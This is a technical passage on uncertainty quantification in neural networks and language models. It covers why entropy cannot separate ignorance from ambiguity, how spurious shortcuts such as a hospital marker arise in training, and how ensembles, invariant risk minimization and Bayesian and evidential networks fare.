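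Low entropy can't offer the same certainty, because a network may be confident and wrong. Theorem 3.2 instead limits how often this happens. With two answers, an entropy of at most 0.056 means that the favoured answer has at least 99%. If that answer is right, the epistemic uncertainty is at most 0.010, and if it is wrong, at least 4.605. Mistakes that large are so costly that a network with a low average loss cannot make many of them. Write $\gamma_\delta$ for the lowest probability that the favoured answer can have when the entropy is at most $\delta$, and $\bar{L}$ for the average loss. Then

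$$\Pr\big(\text{epistemic uncertainty} \leq -\ln \gamma_\delta \,\big|\, H(p) \leq \delta\big) \;\geq\; 1 - \frac{\bar{L}}{-\ln(1-\gamma_\delta)\,\Pr(H(p) \leq \delta)}.$$

If the average loss is 0.2 and 80% of the outputs are this confident, at least 94.6% of the confident answers are right.

The average loss has to be measured where people use the network. At the clinic that prints the marker on every scan, the network gives every patient a 99% probability of a fracture, but only one in ten has one. The average loss there is 4.146, so the theorem guarantees only that at least 10% of the confident answers are right, and 10% are. The entropy is as low as it was at the old hospital, and only labelled scans from the clinic would show that the loss has risen.

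These theorems explain why earlier tests of uncertainty estimates for language models looked so good. Researchers ran most of them on question sets such as TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions with one accepted answer each. If there is no ambiguity, total and epistemic uncertainty are the same thing, and entropy has to track both. Success on such questions can't show that a method separates ignorance from ambiguity. (TriviaQA isn't perfectly clean either. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, put the share of ambiguous questions in it at about 16%.)

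### Testing on questions with several right answers

A fair test needs ambiguous questions for which someone has worked out $p^*$. Tomov and colleagues made two such sets, MAQA\* with 468 questions and AmbigQA\* with 2,553, by adding answer distributions to existing collections. They first reworded each question to ask for a single answer, as in "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?" Then they counted how often English Wikipedia states each answer. They reasoned that a model trained on unlimited text would reproduce the frequencies in that text, and they used Wikipedia as a substitute for the models' training data, which is not public.

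A search through 65 million passages first found those that contained both the question's keyword and the answer. A language model then checked whether each passage stated the fact, since a passage can mention Steve Jobs and Apple without saying that he founded the company. For the fire triangle, the counts were 31 for heat, 32 for fuel and 25 for oxygen, which give a $p^*$ of 0.35, 0.36 and 0.29.

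To estimate a model's $p$, they sampled 30 answers to each question and grouped them by meaning. They tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 14B. They scored each method by the probability that it gives the higher estimate to whichever of two questions has the higher true epistemic uncertainty. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

| Method | TriviaQA | MAQA\* | AmbigQA\* |
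|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy (spread over the meanings of sampled answers) | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Probability of the likeliest answer text | 0.69–0.79 | 0.49–0.56 | 0.56–0.64 |
| SAR (spread weighted by the relevance of words and answers) | 0.73–0.86 | 0.51–0.62 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Iterative prompting | 0.69–0.90 | 0.53–0.60 | 0.56–0.66 |
| Linear readout of a hidden layer | 0.65–0.75 | 0.57–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |
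| Small network reading a hidden layer | 0.69–0.80 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |
| Disagreement among the three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |

The ranges cover the six models, except in the last row, where they cover the base trio and the instruction-tuned trio. Disagreement among models did best on TriviaQA and no better than guessing on MAQA\*. Proposition 3.3 does not apply to iterative prompting, because that method compares several outputs. It puts a candidate answer into the prompt and checks whether the model's answers shift, assuming they won't if the model has learned the subject well. Its performance dropped about as much as that of the other methods.

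Scores were mostly a little higher on AmbigQA\* than on MAQA\*, probably because many AmbigQA\* questions have one dominant answer. The average entropy of $p^*$ is 0.64 on AmbigQA\* and 1.11 on MAQA\*. Within the data, scores fell as ambiguity rose. On the most ambiguous questions, many were below 0.5, which means that higher entropy went with smaller error.

This reversal follows from the definition of epistemic uncertainty. If the truth is an even split, as for scan A, an output of 50/50 has no error and a confident output has a large one. Tomov and colleagues conclude that ambiguity alone does not prevent entropy from revealing ignorance. High entropy would indicate ignorance if all the questions were known to have one right answer, and low entropy would indicate it if they were all known to be evenly split. Entropy fails when the amount of ambiguity varies from question to question and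 nobody knows how much there is.

On MAQA\*, the problem grew with model size. From the smallest Gemma 3 model, with 1 billion weights, to the largest, with 27 billion, the score of semantic entropy rose from 0.78 to 0.93 on TriviaQA, hardly changed on AmbigQA\*, and fell from 0.69 to 0.52 on MAQA\*. Tomov and colleagues suggest that a small model's answers vary mostly because it has not learned the right ones, so its entropy still reflects ignorance. They suggest that a large model matches the true distribution more closely, so more of the variation in its answers reflects real ambiguity.

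The weakest part of the test is $p^*$, which measures how often people write about an answer. By this standard, a model asked to name a princess in the film *Frozen* should say "Elsa" 67% of the time and "Anna" 33%, because the counts were 188 and 91. A model that says "Elsa" 99% of the time is never wrong, but its measured epistemic uncertainty is about 0.9. Instruction-tuned models often settle on a single answer, and it's doubtful that this reflects a lack of knowledge. Tomov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown that language models approach these frequencies as their data grow. Errors in the counts would also pull every method's score towards 0.5.

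Two findings still support the main result. Counts from two other text collections gave similar distributions and scores. Staliūnaitė and her co-authors also found a comparable pattern without using $p^*$, by checking whether a model's answer matched any accepted one. The error rate rose strongly with semantic entropy on unambiguous questions and only weakly on ambiguous ones.

### Information in the hidden layers

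Proposition 3.3 applies only to functions of the output, and a network computes many other quantities before that. Softmax keeps only the differences between scores, so scans A and B could have very different features and still receive the same probabilities. Experiments are needed to determine whether such differences in features reveal ignorance.

In one such experiment, which produced the hidden-layer readouts in the table, Tomov and colleagues trained simple models to predict the true epistemic uncertainty from a language model's activations just before it began to answer. They take the low scores as a sign that hidden layers hold nothing beyond what $p$ describes. That conclusion seems too strong. On MAQA\*, the linear readout beat semantic entropy for all six models, by 0.04 to 0.07, although it mostly did worse on AmbigQA\*. With 468 questions and three-fold cross-validation, each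 readout also had to learn to interpret thousands of activations from only about 312 examples.

Staliūnaitė and colleagues looked for signs of ambiguity in the hidden layers of Llama 3.1 8B. On AmbigQA, their readouts of two layers distinguished ambiguous from unambiguous questions with scores of 0.71 and 0.73, where 0.5 is chance. Measures based on the output reached only about 0.54. The hidden layers had little or no advantage on two other question sets, but one set was very small and the other's ambiguity labels came from a language model.

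In *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026), Mukherjee, Kloft and colleagues trained two separate readouts of the same hidden layer, one to predict the network's errors and one to predict ambiguity. On MAQA\*, their method's score for detecting errors fell from 0.76 on the least ambiguous questions to 0.65 on the most ambiguous, while the score for semantic entropy fell from 0.74 to 0.52. They don't claim to overturn the impossibility result. They trained the ambiguity readout on data about how much the answers to each question vary, which an ordinary training set does not contain.

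### Why one label per scan is not enough

Training a network on ordinary labels to output a second-order distribution, rather than just $p$, does not avoid the problem. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) explains why the network cannot learn from those labels which second-order distribution is right.

In their example, a network predicts from an X-ray whether a bone needs a cast, and it gives 50% to a large group of scans that it cannot tell apart. This could happen at two different hospitals. In the ambiguous hospital, every scan in the group is borderline, and any doctor is equally likely to say yes or no. In the clear-cut hospital, half of the scans in the group plainly need a cast and the other half plainly don't. At both hospitals, one doctor labels each scan, and no scan appears twice.

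In the ambiguous hospital, the next label is "cast" with probability 0.5. In the clear-cut hospital, the next scan is equally likely to be of either kind, so the probability is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. Any sequence of $n$ labels has probability $1/2^n$ in both hospitals, so a million labels are no more useful than ten for telling them apart. The network is perfectly calibrated in both, yet the average epistemic uncertainty of its outputs is 0 in the ambiguous hospital and 0.693 in the clear-cut one. A third hospital, where half of the scans have a true probability of 70% and the rest 30%, would produce labels with the same probabilities, but with an average ambiguity of 0.611 and an average epistemic uncertainty of 0.082.

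This goes further than Proposition 3.3, which does not rule out that a network with a richer output might do better. If the training data look the same in all three hospitals, the labels cannot determine which second-order distribution the network should report. The spread it reports must then come from its design, its training loss or its initial settings. Ahdritz and colleagues therefore agree with earlier critics who called it unsound to learn second-order distributions from single labels.

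A concept from *Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) can make the argument precise. A predictor has this property if no test from a chosen class can reliably tell real outcomes from outcomes drawn at random with the predictor's probabilities. In the clear-cut hospital, a constant prediction of 50% passes every test that cannot tell the scans apart, although 50% is the wrong probability for every scan.

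A second, independent label for every scan would show which scans are ambiguous, because doctors would disagree only on those. But some outcomes, such as whether a patient recovers, happen only once, so they can't be given a second label.

The argument also requires that the network cannot tell the scans in the group apart. A better network might learn to do so in the clear-cut hospital, and its loss on new scans would then fall from 0.693 towards zero. One label per scan is enough to measure that fall, and so to show that the earlier doubt was epistemic. But if every network so far has failed to split a group, such labels can't establish that the group is ambiguous, because a network that can split it may not exist yet.

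### What assumptions about the data can add

*Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* (Barber, 2020) proves a related result about error bars. Suppose a hospital wants an interval for each new scan that contains the true probability of a fracture 90% of the time, whatever the relation between scans and fractures. If scans never repeat, any method that achieves this must produce intervals that also contain the label itself, 0 or 1, at least 90% of the time. This is because the data never rule out the possibility that each scan's true probability equals its label, so the intervals have to allow for it.

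Data with one label per scan can support a claim of near-certainty, but not a claim that the chances are even. If the true probability is 0.5 for every scan, Barber's bound gives an average interval length of at least 0.9, however much data the hospital collects. The hospital could match that without any data by answering "between 0 and 1" nine times out of ten and giving an empty interval the tenth time. If the true probability is 0.99 for every scan, the bound drops to 0.05.

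This result depends on inputs never repeating. Lee and Barber (2021), in *Distribution-free inference for regression*, compare the number of distinct inputs that commonly occur, $M$, with the square of the number of examples, $n$. The intervals cannot shrink to nothing when $M$ is far larger than $n^2$, but they can when it is far smaller, at best in proportion to $M^{1/4}/n^{1/2}$. The square appears because $n$ examples form about $n^2/2$ pairs. With 10,000 examples and a million equally common inputs, about 50 pairs will share an input, each giving two labels for it, even though most of the inputs never appear in the examples.

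X-ray images almost never repeat pixel for pixel. A hospital could create repeats by describing each scan coarsely, say by the patient's age and the type of injury. But $p^*$ would then be conditional on that description rather than the image, and any uncertainty due to the omitted details would count as ambiguity.

A more common approach is to assume that similar scans have similar true probabilities, so that a scan's neighbours can serve as repeats. If we know how smoothly the probability varies, averaging over the nearest neighbours gives intervals that shrink as the data grow. The amount of data needed rises quickly with the number of features, $d$. If the probability changes at most in proportion to the distance between scans, the error shrinks like $n^{-1/(2+d)}$, where $n$ is the number of scans. Halving the error takes 16 times as much data with two features and about 4 million times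 as much with twenty.

Methods that rely on such an assumption may work well in practice, since Barber's theorem only rules out a guarantee that holds for all possible data. But single labels cannot confirm the assumption. If the chosen similarity measure places scans of broken and sound bones from the clear-cut hospital close together, averaging over them gives 50% with a narrow interval, as it would for ambiguous scans.

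## Why spurious confidence looks like earned confidence

The network assigns 99% confidence to scan C because of the hospital's marker, the same confidence it assigns to a scan with an obvious break. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* cites real pneumonia classifiers that similarly relied on hospital identifiers. The two outputs match because training produces both in the same way, by increasing the weight of whatever lowers the loss.

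### How training produces a shortcut

As before, half of the training scans show a fracture. In this example, the marker appears on 99% of the fractured wrists and 1% of the sound ones. The marker looks the same every time, so a few weights are enough to detect it. Fractures vary in place, angle and shape, so the network needs several layers to recognize them.

Suppose 99 of 100 marked scans show a fracture. Under the cross-entropy loss, each scan pushes on the scores in proportion to the probability that the network assigned to the wrong answer. At first the network assigns 50% to each answer, so each scan pushes with a strength of 0.5. The 99 scans with a fracture push the marker's weight up and the one without pushes it down, which leaves a net push of 49. All 100 scans push towards using the break, because whether a break is present gives the right answer every time.

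| Probability of fracture on marked scans | Net push on the marker's weight | Net push towards using the break |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 49 | 50 |
| 90% | 9 | 10.8 |
| 99% | 0 | 1.98 |

As the marker's weight grows, the errors on the 99 fractured scans shrink and the error on the exception grows. When the network's confidence reaches 99%, the pushes on the marker cancel (99 × 0.01 = 1 × 0.99) and its weight stops growing. The network is now calibrated, since 99% of marked scans show fractures. The break is still the better predictor, but the push towards using it has fallen from 50 to 1.98 because little error is left to correct.

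Half of that remaining push comes from the single exception. If the network memorizes that scan, the push towards the break falls by half and nothing keeps the marker's weight low any longer, so the confidence can rise above 99%.

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) proved in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* that a shortcut develops this way in a two-layer network. (SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is the usual training method, which updates the weights on random batches of examples.) Each input is a list of $d$ values, all of them +1 or −1. The answer depends on whether the first two values differ, so neither is useful without the other. The third value is a cue that matches the answer in all but a fraction $\lambda$ of the examples, and the remaining values are noise.

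At first the cue and the harder feature both grow exponentially, but the cue's head start is larger by a factor of about $\sqrt{d}$, or 100 for inputs with 10,000 values. Soon the network's answer depends almost entirely on the cue. Its score then favours the answer the cue indicates by about the same margin whether the cue is right or wrong, so its confidence is about the same in both cases. In the last and longest phase, the cue suppresses the harder feature's growth, even though the training data would be enough to learn that feature if there were no cue. Accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the cue is right and 0% where it is wrong.

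The proof requires exceptions to become rarer as the inputs get longer. If they remain a fixed fraction, the harder feature can catch up, and LaBonte and Muthukumar calculated when this happens for a single idealized neuron. While only the cue is in use, the odds in favour of the cue's answer settle at $(1-\lambda)/\lambda$, which matches how often the cue is right. From there the harder feature grows at the rate

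$$R(\lambda) = 2\lambda(1-\lambda)\,\ln\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}.$$

For $\lambda = 0.01$, the factor $2\lambda(1-\lambda)$ is 0.0198, the same push per scan as in the last row of the table. If the harder feature starts with a strength of 0.01, it overtakes the cue after 13 units of training time when one example in 10 is an exception, 59 units when one in 100 is, and 404 units when one in 1,000 is. Even then, the network retains the cue. In simulations, some neurons learned the harder feature while others kept using the cue.

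### What makes a feature easy to learn

The network relies on the marker because it is easier to learn than the break, but researchers define "easy" in different ways. Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, consider a feature's strength in the input and how much it varies. In the first steps of training, a feature's contribution to the output grows in proportion to its squared strength times how unevenly it occurs across the two answers. For the marker, this unevenness is 0.495 − 0.005 = 0.49 as a share of all scans, compared with 0.50 for a feature that appears on every fractured scan and no others. If the marker is also twice as strong as that feature, its contribution grows about four times as fast.

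Variation matters a little later. If the marker's variation relative to its strength is 20 times smaller than the break's, the break contributes at most about 0.07 to the output, where the two answers are −1 and 1. Yang and colleagues also trained a small image network on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which most examples of each digit share a colour. The output depended almost entirely on colour until the second pass through the data.

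*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves, under an approximation suited to very wide networks, that a network learns spurious features faster early in training. In the model used in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026), training on all the data at every step also favours shortcuts, but the randomness of small batches favours the correct features in the long run. LaBonte and Muthukumar's network trained on random batches and still settled on the cue, but their proof assumes large batches and covers a limited training time, so the two results need not conflict. Ease of learning does not fully explain shortcuts, since the survey on shortcuts notes that networks sometimes adopt a spurious feature that is no easier to learn than the relevant ones.

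### Why a held-out test rewards the marker

Developers usually check a network on held-out data, which come from the same source as the training data but weren't used in training. Suppose the hospital tests three networks this way. The first uses only the marker. The second uses only the bone and is right on 97% of scans with a fracture and 97% of scans without one, and its errors are unrelated to the marker. The third combines the marker and the bone as well as possible for this hospital. All three are then used at the clinic that prints the marker on every scan, where one patient in ten has a fracture.

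| Network uses | Accuracy at the hospital | Average loss at the hospital | Accuracy at the clinic | Average loss at the clinic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marker only | 99% | 0.056 | 10% | 4.146 |
| Bone only | 97% | 0.135 | 97% | 0.135 |
| Marker and bone | 99% | 0.025 | 10% | 1.442 |

The bone-only network scores lowest on the held-out test, although it is the only one of the three that works at the clinic. A calibration check at the hospital would not identify it either, because all three are perfectly calibrated there. The network with the best test score gives most of the clinic's unbroken wrists a 75% probability of a fracture, because the marker's odds of 99 to 1 for a fracture outweigh the bone's odds of about 32 to 1 against one.

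A larger test set from the same hospital would only measure these figures more precisely. The marker-only network would get every unfractured wrist with the marker and every fractured wrist without it wrong. But these exceptions make up 1% of the scans, so overall they would look like an ordinary error rate of 1%.

Choosing a network's settings by its score on such a test can increase its reliance on the marker. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, proved this for linear regression with a penalty on large weights, a standard way to prevent overfitting. In their setup, the label depends only on a core feature, and a spurious feature is correlated with that core feature. With enough data and no penalty, the fitted model on average does not rely on the spurious feature. But at the penalty that gives the lowest loss on new data from the same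 source, the model does rely on it, and a slightly larger penalty would increase that reliance. A developer who tunes the penalty to get the best score on held-out scans would therefore end up with a model that relies somewhat on the marker.

### An ensemble whose members made the same mistakes

Comparing several networks might expose a shortcut that can't be detected from one. An ensemble is a group of networks trained separately on the same task, and researchers often treat disagreement among them as a sign of epistemic uncertainty. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) includes an early test of whether this works for shortcuts. Simplicity bias is the tendency of training to find simple rules.

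Shah and colleagues built artificial data in which they could rank features by simplicity. A linear feature separates the two answers with one cut. A 7-slab feature needs six cuts, because the answers alternate over seven stretches of the line. To find out which features a trained network used, they shuffled the values of one group of features among the examples and checked whether the network's outputs changed.

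When every feature predicted the answer perfectly, the networks used only the simplest one, even when there were 249 harder features. The same happened with images that showed either a handwritten 0 above a car or a handwritten 1 above a truck. Shuffling the digits reduced the performance of four standard image networks to about chance. Shuffling the vehicles left their scores essentially unchanged, although a network trained on the vehicles alone could reach 95.4% accuracy. The networks were therefore just as confident when the vehicle did not match the digit as when it did.

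Networks could also rely on a simple feature when more complex ones were more accurate. In the noisy version of the LMS-7 data, the linear feature was uninformative for 10% of the examples, so it could give at most 95% accuracy, while each of the 49 seven-slab features gave 100%. Networks trained without the linear feature learned the slabs and reached about 100%. With the linear feature present, they relied on it alone and got 94% to 95% of new examples right, even after a search over 180 combinations of training settings. Most of these networks fitted more than 99% of the training examples, so they had memorized many of the cases that the linear feature could not decide.

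For the ensemble test, Shah and colleagues raised the noise to 50%, which limits the linear feature to 75% accuracy. Single networks and ensembles of three, five and ten all reached 75%. Every member had learned the same linear feature and misclassified the same examples, so combining their answers corrected nothing. On other data, where all the features were equally simple 5-slabs, different networks learned different features, and ensembles of five and ten improved accuracy by about 15% and 20%, respectively.

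### An ensemble whose members disagreed

In *Trust Me, I Know the Way*, Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann (2025) reported what looks like the opposite result. They grouped handwritten digits into three classes (1 to 3, 4 to 6 and 7 to 9) and trained ensembles of three small networks on 10,000 images. In some training sets, they coloured 50%, 95% or 100% of the images red, green or blue according to class. In others, the cue was a single coloured pixel in the corner. They then tested the ensembles on uncoloured images of zero, a digit none of the networks had seen.

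After training with a strong colour cue, the ensemble's three members were each nearly certain but gave conflicting answers, so the mutual information was close to its maximum. With three classes, that maximum is 1.099, which requires each member to choose a different class with full confidence. If two agree and one dissents, the mutual information is 0.637. Ensembles trained without a cue gave widely varying results, and few images produced complete disagreement. The single-pixel cue had a weaker effect than full colour.

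These charts cover only the 20% of predictions with the least confidence. Three networks that picked among three classes at random would all give different answers on 22% of the images, so the charts alone can't show whether the disagreement was typical. But Wimmer and colleagues report this disagreement for virtually all test images when the colour cue was perfect, which would suggest that each network had its own default answer for an uncoloured image.

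They also measured how much the networks had learned about the digits themselves by testing them on uncoloured digits from 1 to 9. Accuracy was 97% after training without a cue and 95% when half of the training images had been coloured. It fell to 67% when 95% had been coloured and to 41% when all had, not far above the 33% expected from guessing.

### Agreement when the cue is present

The two experiments differ in what the test images contained. Shah and colleagues tested their ensembles on data that still contained the linear feature, which all members had learned to use in the same way. Wimmer and colleagues removed the colour from theirs. Training had fixed how their networks responded to red, green and blue images but not to uncoloured ones, so chance differences between the networks could determine the answer.

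Neither paper makes this comparison, so the explanation is an inference, but two details in Wimmer and colleagues' work support it. They note that an ensemble might show no conflict if all its members learned the same shortcut. They also found strong disagreement on uncoloured digits from 1 to 9 after training with a perfect colour cue, at least among the least confident predictions. The unfamiliar shape of the zeros therefore cannot be the only cause of the disagreement.

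When every training image had the coloured pixel, the members began to agree again on uncoloured zeros later in training, so removing a cue does not guarantee disagreement. Removing the colour also may not have removed the cue, because a white stroke in a colour image has red, green and blue at full strength. The networks may therefore have received all three cues at once, which could explain why they were so certain. A more direct test would be to colour the zeros red. If the inference is right, the members should all confidently predict "1 to 3".

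In the hospital example, an ensemble would therefore flag the wrong scans. Its members might disagree about a scan without the marker. At the clinic that prints the marker on every scan, they would agree on 99% for healthy wrists, and their agreement would look like confirmation. A hospital with two equally simple cues, such as a marker and a coloured border, would be an exception. Some members might learn one cue and some the other, as they did with the 5-slab features, so their predictions could differ on a scan with only one of the cues.

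### What pooled data cannot determine

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) prove in *ZIN* that no training method can use inputs and answers alone to find the break and discard the marker. They call a feature invariant if it directly causes the answer, because its relationship to the answer then stays the same when other conditions change. Their argument starts with an example, told here in terms of X-rays.

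Suppose that pooled data from two equally large hospitals contain two yes-or-no features, a reading of the bone and a marker. The bone reading matches the answer 75% of the time and the marker 85%. Two different histories could have produced exactly these data:

| | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| History 1: bone reading matches the answer | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| History 1: marker matches the answer | 80% | 90% | 85% |
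| History 2: bone reading matches the answer | 80% | 70% | 75% |
| History 2: marker matches the answer | 85% | 85% | 85% |

Only the bone reading is stable in the first history, and only the marker is stable in the second. Each combination of bone reading, marker and answer occurs equally often in both histories. For example, all three match in 63.75% of the scans. More scans would therefore never show which feature to trust at a third hospital. Lin and colleagues' Theorem 1 shows more generally that, for any data of this kind, another process with different invariant features could have produced the same distribution.

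An experiment with coloured digits demonstrated the problem. In one dataset, the digit's shape was a stable predictor of the answer and its colour was not. In the other, the roles were reversed. In testing, the unstable feature matched the answer only 10% of the time. Ordinary training gave 14.5% accuracy on the first test and 80.1% on the second, because the networks relied on colour both times. A method called EIIL, which uses a first network's predictions to infer how to divide the data into sources, got 67.2% and 17.8%, because it favoured shape both times. A method that was given the source of each image got 66.4% and 84.7%. So whether reliance on colour is a shortcut depends on how the data was produced, and each of the first two methods succeeds only when the feature it favours is the stable one.

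A radiologist's knowledge that printed markers don't cause fractures is the kind of outside information that the theorem requires. Lin and colleagues show that less explicit information, such as the date of each scan, can also be enough. This works only if the relationship between the stable features and the answer stays the same across dates while each spurious feature's relationship to the answer changes. In a simulation where a spurious feature matched the answer 99.9% of the time in the first half of the period and 70% in the second, using the date raised accuracy in the worst test condition from 57% to 85%.

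The hospital's name fails the first condition if one hospital sees more fractures than another, because the name then helps to predict the answer even when the bone evidence is the same. A program also can't create the extra information by labeling each scan based on its image and answer, because Lin and colleagues prove that such labels would violate the same condition.

### How much several hospitals help

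Knowing which hospital each scan came from solves the two-history example, because it shows which feature's reliability changes. With more features, it may not be enough. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyses invariant risk minimization, the method that did well on both of Lin and colleagues' datasets. This method looks for features on which the same classifier is best in every environment (source of data).

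Their model assumes unlimited data from each environment and features that follow bell curves around an average set by the answer. The answer produces the features, which suits X-rays better than Lin and colleagues' setup, since a fracture causes what the X-ray shows. Some features behave the same in every environment, and $d_e$ others change between environments. If the input is a linear mixture of these features, the method finds the right classifier when there are more than $d_e$ environments. With $d_e$ or fewer, its solution relies on the features that change.

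Suppose two markers have average strengths of 1 and 2 on scans of fractured wrists at one hospital and 2 and 1 at another, with the signs reversed for sound wrists. Each marker's average changes between the hospitals, but their sum averages 3 for fractured wrists at both, so it looks stable. At a third hospital, where both markers average 1 for fractured wrists, the sum would average 2, which would show that it isn't stable.

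When the input mixes the features non-linearly, as images do, the guarantee is weaker still. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that a classifier can behave almost exactly like the right one in all the training environments but behave like an ordinarily trained classifier in a sufficiently different environment. If the spurious correlations are reversed in that environment, its accuracy is close to zero. They prove that such a classifier exists and scores nearly as well as possible on the method's own objective, but not that training will find it.

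How much the hospitals differ matters more than how many there are. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, prove for a linear model that if the spurious features relate to the answer in the same way in every environment, no amount of data is enough to identify the stable ones, so ten hospitals with the same marking policy are no better than one. If the environments differ in enough directions, the amount of data needed is inversely proportional to the square of the difference, so doubling the difference cuts the number of scans needed to a quarter.

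Zhou and colleagues found that invariant risk minimization's accuracy on the worst group of Colored MNIST images was 61% when the link between colour and label was the same in every training environment, and 84% when the link differed strongly between environments. Similar gains on photographs of faces and birds are harder to interpret, because in those experiments the researchers also weakened the spurious link, which would help any method.

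Even when the hospitals differ enough, finding the stable features may take too long. Under an unproven assumption about the difficulty of a related problem, Zhou and colleagues construct cases that an exhaustive search could solve with a moderate number of examples but no fast algorithm could. These are worst cases, and comparing features one at a time can be enough if the spurious features' correlations with the answer clearly change between hospitals while the stable features' correlations do not.

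## Ensembles, Bayesian networks and evidential networks

In the coin example, the spread of the second-order distribution reflected how much evidence supported the 50%. A standard network outputs only the mean of this distribution. *probly* (2026) describes second-order distributions as the most prominent way to represent epistemic uncertainty in machine learning. There are three main ways to get one from a neural network. Bayesian networks use many settings of the weights at once, ensembles train several networks, and evidential networks output the second-order distribution directly. One label per scan cannot determine the right spread, so each approach has to add something to the data, and how far the result can be trusted depends on what it adds.

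### A distribution over weights

A Bayesian network starts from a prior, $p(w)$, which gives the plausibility of each setting $w$ of the weights before training. Bayes' rule multiplies this by the probability that the setting gives to all $N$ training labels:

$$p(w \mid \text{data}) \;\propto\; p(w)\prod_{n=1}^{N} p(y_n \mid x_n, w) \;=\; p(w)\, e^{-N L(w)}$$

Here $L(w)$ is the average cross-entropy loss, so settings that fit badly lose plausibility exponentially fast. The resulting distribution over weights is called the posterior. Each setting gives its own probability of a fracture for a new scan, so a distribution over weights also gives a second-order distribution over that probability. If two settings fit the training data equally well but give scan B fracture probabilities of 90% and 10%, both remain plausible. The average is then 50%, with a large spread, and a few more scans of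 the implant would eliminate one of the settings.

MacKay (1992) and Neal (1995) first developed this approach for neural networks. Nobody can calculate the posterior exactly for a large network, because that would mean summing over every setting of millions of weights. Gillis and Trappenberg review the substitutes. Variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution, often a separate bell curve for each weight, which doubles the number of values to learn. The Laplace approximation fits a bell curve around the weights of a network after ordinary training. Sampling methods draw settings in proportion to their plausibility and come closest to the true posterior, but they require a great deal of computation. A 2021 study that ran such sampling at large scale confirmed that the less computationally demanding approximations often differ from it substantially.

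The substitute that needs the least computation uses dropout, a training technique that switches off a random share of the network's units at every step to prevent overfitting. Gal and Ghahramani proposed in 2016 to leave dropout on during use, run the same input many times and treat the outputs as draws from an approximate posterior. Suppose four units each add 1 to the score for a fracture, and the total of 4 gives a probability of 98%. If dropout switches off half the units on average and doubles the others to compensate, the score ranges from 0 to 8 and the probability from 50% to nearly 100%, with a mean of 93%.

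This spread depends on the dropout rate and on how the score is divided among units. If training on 1,000 scans and on a million scans happened to produce the same weights, the spread would be the same too. The thinned networks are also similar to one another, so their outputs tend to agree even on unfamiliar inputs. A 2019 comparison by Ovadia and colleagues found that dropout generally did worse than separately trained networks when the data shifted.

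### Several networks, or one that reports its evidence

In 2017, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed deep ensembles, which train several networks, commonly five, on the same data from different random starting weights and average their predictions. The method needs no explicit prior. In 2020, Fort and colleagues explained that it works well because separate training runs reach different solutions, while dropout and most variational methods explore the area around only one.

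Benchmarks from 2019 and 2020 made deep ensembles the standard for comparison. According to Gillis and Trappenberg, later studies found that the ensembles' lead narrows once each member is properly calibrated, and that methods using fewer computing resources recover much of the benefit. Sharing weights to save these resources can also remove the disagreement that makes an ensemble useful. A 2026 study found that members behaved almost identically in BatchEnsemble, a 2020 method in which they differ only by small adjustments to shared weights.

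Evidential networks need only one run. Sensoy and colleagues, and separately Malinin and Gales, introduced this kind of classifier in 2018. The network outputs the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over sets of probabilities that sum to one. With $K$ answers it has $K$ positive parameters, $m_1, \dots, m_K$, and

$$\text{mean probability of answer } i = \frac{m_i}{S}, \qquad S = \sum_{j} m_j .$$

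The total $S$ works like a count of observations. For the three answers fresh fracture, healed fracture and no fracture, parameters of (20, 8, 2) and (2, 0.8, 0.2) both give a fresh fracture a mean probability of 67%, but the standard deviation of that probability is 0.085 with the first set and 0.236 with the second. With two answers, the Dirichlet is called a Beta distribution. This is the belief from the coin example, with parameters $h+1$ and $t+1$ after $h$ heads and $t$ tails. Unlike someone tossing a coin, who can count the tosses, an evidential network has to learn what count to output for each scan.

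Some researchers prefer to represent uncertainty with a set of probabilities rather than a distribution over them. If two ensemble members give 90% and 10%, the set, called a credal set, is the range from 10% to 90%, with no claim about which values are more likely. If every member gives the same wrong probability, the set shrinks to that value, so it cannot reveal a shared mistake either. *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) compares both representations on the same underlying network, so that differences in training cannot affect the comparison.

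### Splitting the entropy

To get separate numbers for ambiguity and epistemic uncertainty, researchers usually split the entropy of the average prediction. Take $M$ ensemble members with predictions $p_1, \dots, p_M$ and average $\bar p$. The average divergence of a member from $\bar p$ is

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \mathrm{KL}(p_m \,\|\, \bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m\sum_i p_{m,i}\ln p_{m,i} \;-\; \sum_i\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_m p_{m,i}\Big)\ln \bar p_i .$$

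The first term on the right is minus the average entropy of the members. The bracket in the second term is just $\bar p_i$, so that term, with its minus sign, is the entropy of $\bar p$. Rearranging gives

$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m)}_{\text{average member entropy}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \mathrm{KL}(p_m\,\|\,\bar p)}_{\text{mutual information}} .$$

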